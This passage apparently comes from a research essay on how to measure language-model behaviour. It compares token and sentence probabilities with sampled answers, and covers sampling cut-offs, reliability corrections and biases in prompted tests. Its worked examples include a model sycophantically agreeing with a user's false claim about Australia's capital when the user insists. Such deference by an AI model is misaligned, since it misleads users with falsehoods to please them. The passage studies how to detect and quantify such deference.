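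But this distribution depends on more than the model. In the equipment-log experiment, the sampling settings removed the false answer entirely in 357 of 480 cases for Gemma and 449 of 480 for Qwen. An evaluator who saw no false answers in those cases would have learned more about the settings than about the model, because the same weights could give false answers under looser settings. The prompts and the judge can also change the result.

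This objection is weak if the claim is about a particular product, because the settings are part of the product. Probabilities also depend on prompts. Mistral's scores of 84% and 50% and Gemma's shifts of 59 and 8 points all came from answer-token probabilities.

Rare behaviour is a more serious problem for the output-first position, because a test of ordinary size will usually miss behaviour that a busy service may produce every day. This limits what the evaluator can observe, but it is not a reason to define the behaviour differently, because a low rate is still a rate of written responses, even if estimating it requires probabilities.

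### Two properties or one noisy measure?

Some researchers see no need to choose between the two. Bondielli and colleagues describe likelihood ranking and prompted answers as related but distinct properties, even though the gap between them largely disappeared when the likelihood score was computed with the question and options in the prompt. Pasternak (2026) goes further in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, suggesting that sentence probabilities measure something like language production, while answers to questions measure something like comprehension.

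Pasternak tested 17 models on emphasis. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. In every model, comparing the probabilities of the two sentences identified the good answer more often than chance. Choosing between the sentences when prompted was too hard for the small models, but Gemma 4 31B was right 95.3% of the time with one prompt, well above its result from sentence probabilities.

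The suggested reason is that models rarely add capitals or bold type unprompted, so the probability of an emphasised sentence is a poor guide to whether the emphasis is right. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random punctuation. Accuracy fell on both measures, but usually by less with choice prompts. Choice prompts significantly beat sentence probabilities in twelve cases, up from five.

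The prediction succeeded, but this doesn't establish that there are two properties. Both measures could reflect a single body of knowledge, with the strange punctuation adding more noise to the sentence probabilities.

A low correlation isn't enough either, because noise lowers correlations. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

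where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If two measures capture exactly the same thing and each has a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation will be 0.5. For noise alone to reduce it to 0.25, both reliabilities would have to be around 0.25. Song, Mahowald and Hu found correlations no higher than 0.25 between a model's answers and its own sentence probabilities, but they had excluded the easiest pairs, which probably lowered the figure.

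An evaluator can estimate reliability by repeating each measure with different wordings. If different questions about the same sentences correlate at 0.7 with one another but at only 0.2 with sentence probabilities, noise in the questions can't explain the gap. The evaluator should also estimate the reliability of the probabilities, using several sentence pairs that test the same rule.

Even a reliable disagreement may come from bias. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reports correlations of mostly 0.10 to 0.25 between the two measures on inferences such as the one from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". The probability measure compared that conclusion with "The movie is excellent", which has an advantage because it is one word shorter. In the two-option question Cho describes, the expected answer was always 1, so a model that tends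 to answer "1" would score well. These biases could produce a low correlation even if both measures capture the same ability.

Better evidence would be one intervention that changes only the first measure and another that changes only the second. A measure that was merely noisier would tend to miss both changes. The steering experiments on Llama 2 come close, because steering towards refusal changed one measure and steering towards sycophancy changed the other. However, the sycophancy result came mostly from one small model. For Pasternak's distinction, researchers could test whether sentence probabilities predict where a model puts emphasis in its own writing, and whether its choices predict how it interprets emphasis in a user's message. If each measure predicted its own outcome better than the other did, that would be a good reason to treat them as measures of two properties.

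### Knowledge, disposition and risk

The positions conflict less once we specify what we are claiming about the model. Suppose a model assigns "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a much higher probability than the same sentence with "Sydney". This is good evidence that the model has learned the fact, but not that it would correct a user who thinks the capital is Sydney.

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. To find out whether the model is disposed to defer to users, an evaluator has to vary the conditions. Suppose the model says "Yes" to the false claim with probability 1% when the user merely asks and 20% when the user insists, and otherwise says "No". "No" ranks first both times, but the twentyfold increase is evidence of deference. Probabilities work well for detecting such changes if the model answers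 immediately, much as a letter predicted the tool call right after it. If the model reasons first or replies at length, the evaluator should compare sampled responses under the same conditions.

The risk in deployment also depends on how often users insist and how the product samples. If one user in ten insists and nucleus sampling is set at 90%, the cut-off removes "Yes" for users who merely ask, so the model never agrees with them. It still agrees with 20% of those who insist, or about 20,000 times in a million conversations. At 75%, the cut-off removes "Yes" for those users too, and the number falls to zero. The model has the same knowledge of the capital and the same tendency to defer at both settings, but it gives users the wrong answer only at 90%.
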